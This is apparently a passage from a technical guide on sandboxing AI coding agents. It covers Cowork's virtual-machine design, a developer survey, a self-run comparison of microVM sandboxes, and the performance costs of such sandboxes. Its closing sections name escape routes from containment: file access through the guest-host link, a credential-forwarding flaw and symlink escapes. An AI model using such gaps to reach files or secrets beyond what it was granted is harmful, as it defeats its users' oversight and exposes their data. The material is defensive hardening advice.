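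In claude.ai, the code never runs on the user's computer. Anthropic has to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another, and it chose gVisor partly because attackers had tested it for years.

Claude Code's users can usually read a shell command, so Anthropic considers it reasonable to ask them about exceptions. An office worker can't be expected to judge a `find` command that deletes files. Anthropic therefore wanted Cowork to have a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on the user's judgement. Cowork uses the virtualization software built into macOS and Windows to run a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain.

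At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop to the host and kept code execution inside the machine. The agent can now help the user fix a failed machine. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the machine still limits the files and connections available to everything the agent executes.

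Local MCP servers also moved to the host, partly because some need to reach programs there. They run outside the virtual machine's protection, so administrators have to vet them like any other software.

Isolation also hides activity inside the guest from a company's security software, which can observe the virtual machine only as a single process. This makes intrusions harder to detect for companies that rely on such software. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

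### SideKernel and the people who don't use a sandbox

SideKernel, which Prasakis presented in October 2026, is a microVM sandbox for running Claude Code on a Mac. He first asked developers why they did or didn't use a sandbox. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents:

| Use of a sandbox | People | Share of agent users |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one and stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
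| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Prasakis suspects that real use is lower than 38%, since a third of the agent users worked in security. But the question may have missed some sandbox users. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share would rise to 49%. Some probably didn't, because Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and 87% of the agent users used Claude Code.

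The 33 current and former users could name several difficulties:

| Difficulty | People |
|---|---|
| Setting up the shell, tools and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports, localhost or networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |

Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties, while six of the seven former users said the security wasn't worth the effort. These numbers are small, and Prasakis treats the informal survey as a source of ideas for his design, not as a measurement of all developers.

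A more convenient sandbox might persuade the people who gave up to try again. It would do less for the largest group, since 21 of the 35 who had never used one had never considered it. A sandbox that is on by default would cover them without their having to choose it.

SideKernel addresses the three main complaints. Typing `sidekernel` starts a new microVM with the current directory shared and writable. A small program in the guest detects new ports and makes them available on the Mac, so a test server works in the browser without configuration. Claude Code is already installed, and SideKernel copies the user's skills and plugins into the guest. The Claude credentials stay on the host except during a first login inside the sandbox, and a proxy on the host adds them to requests.

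Some of these conveniences weaken the limits. The guest can alter the project's git hooks, which violates NVIDIA's third mandatory control. A `save` command stores installed packages, including any malicious ones, for all later sandboxes, so it is safer to save before running unknown code than after.

The network can only be fully open or closed to everything except Anthropic's API. Alice's tests could run with it closed, but `pip install` would require opening it fully.

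### A comparison by the author of one product

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests, which he derived from the complaints in the survey. A sandbox passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
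| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

He developed SideKernel, one of the products tested, and also wrote and ran the tests. He acknowledges the bias. To limit it, he set the criteria in advance and scored only whether each feature existed, noting separately how awkward it was to use. But the tests are based on the complaints that SideKernel was built to address, so they still favour it.

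The totals also give every feature the same weight, so pasting an image into Claude counts as much as restricting the network to chosen domains. SideKernel failed four tests, and three of them affect security: it has no domain allowlist, no record of the domains contacted and no store for the user's own secrets. Docker Sandboxes also failed four, but those concerned the clipboard, sharing a login with the host and detecting file changes on the host. For Alice's installation, the allowlist matters most, and all three products with a total of 12 have one.

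Docker Sandboxes might score higher today, since Docker (2026) describes clipboard support for text and images in its November 2026 release notes. Since version 0.39.0, a project can also include a file that defines its whole sandbox, including the workspace, ports and resource limits. This addresses the complaint about setting everything up from scratch.

SideKernel's score shows how many convenient features it has. The comparison didn't measure speed or resistance to attack, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

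### Startup, memory and file access

Firecracker's specification sets a start time of 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of less than 5 MB, according to Docker's article on its own sandboxes. Wang and Zheng's rough startup figure for Firecracker, in the Sandlock paper, was close to the specification's. Docker warns that the specification's figures don't apply to its own product, which uses a different monitor. For its cloud service, Docker claims a start in the "low hundreds of milliseconds", according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026), but there is no published method behind that figure.

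A full Linux system like the one in Alice's script usually takes several seconds to boot, because it starts many services after the kernel. That hardly matters for one long test suite, but an agent that started a new machine for every short command would spend most of its time waiting. To avoid this, the agent can keep one machine for a whole task. Services with many users can keep a pool of machines ready, as Podala Narasimha describes for Kubernetes.

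The 5 MB covers only Firecracker's overhead, and the guest's kernel and programs need memory too. Alice's guest may take up to 2 GB, and the host often doesn't get that memory back until the machine stops. Ten such machines could occupy 20 GB, whereas ten bubblewrap sandboxes use little more memory than the commands inside them.

File access depends on where the files are. A program that reads the virtual disk benefits from the guest's own cache. With a shared folder, many operations need a round trip to the host, which slows down tools that check thousands of files, such as `git status`. Docker Sandboxes caches reads by default to reduce these trips, and Docker advises against sharing a network drive, where every access also crosses the network. Its documentation gives no timings, so the best guide is a test on the actual project. Alice can run this once in a shared folder and once in a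 private clone:

```
time git status
time .venv/bin/python -m pytest
```

If the shared folder is much slower, the clone is the better choice for both speed and safety.

### What the machine doesn't protect

A virtual machine protects only what is not shared with it. Its separate kernel does not protect a shared home directory, a login token in the guest or an office network that the guest can reach.

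Faults in the connections between guest and host have weakened real products. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that researchers had reached a Mac's files from Claude Cowork's local virtual machine, and that Anthropic had partially mitigated the problem. PCQuest describes a flaw that let Docker Sandboxes send stored credentials to destinations the user hadn't approved, until version 0.55.0 (30 November 2026) enforced the approved list.

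The best protection is to share little. One project folder is enough for most tasks, and it can be read-only if the agent can work on a copy. Cowork also offers a mode in which the agent can change files but not delete them. This prevents some accidents, but the agent can still overwrite a file with nonsense. If the folder has to be writable, Alice should review changes to git hooks, editor settings and scripts before she uses the project on the host.

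Secrets should stay out of the shared folder, the guest and the base image. The image is easy to forget because people copy and publish it long after making it. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in public container images. In the first round of 100 images, strangers used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute of publication, and all of them within 15 minutes. A key in an image on Alice's own disk isn't exposed in this way until she shares the image.

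The experiment also supports giving keys few permissions. In a later round, nobody used the restricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys to run up model charges, although the bots emptied accounts behind unrestricted keys. An external proxy that adds credentials to requests keeps the credentials from being copied, but it has to correctly restrict where it sends them, as the flaw in Docker Sandboxes showed.

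Alice has to update the host and the guest separately. The base image contains its own kernel, Python and libraries, so she should rebuild it regularly and delete machines made from the old one. On the host, the monitor, the kernel's virtualization code, the file server and the proxy all handle requests from the guest. Docker's November 2026 notes list several fixes in this area. Since version 0.51.0 of Docker Sandboxes, for example, symbolic links can no longer lead the copy command outside a shared directory. Since 0.54.0, Docker Sandboxes refuses a saved mount at startup if its source now resolves to a different directory.

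The monitor can also run in its own sandbox. Firecracker includes a launcher that confines it with namespaces, a cgroup and a separate user account. In Alice's script, QEMU runs under her account, so a command that escaped through a flaw in QEMU could read her home directory. Running QEMU under a separate account, with access only to the disk images and `/dev/kvm`, would prevent that.
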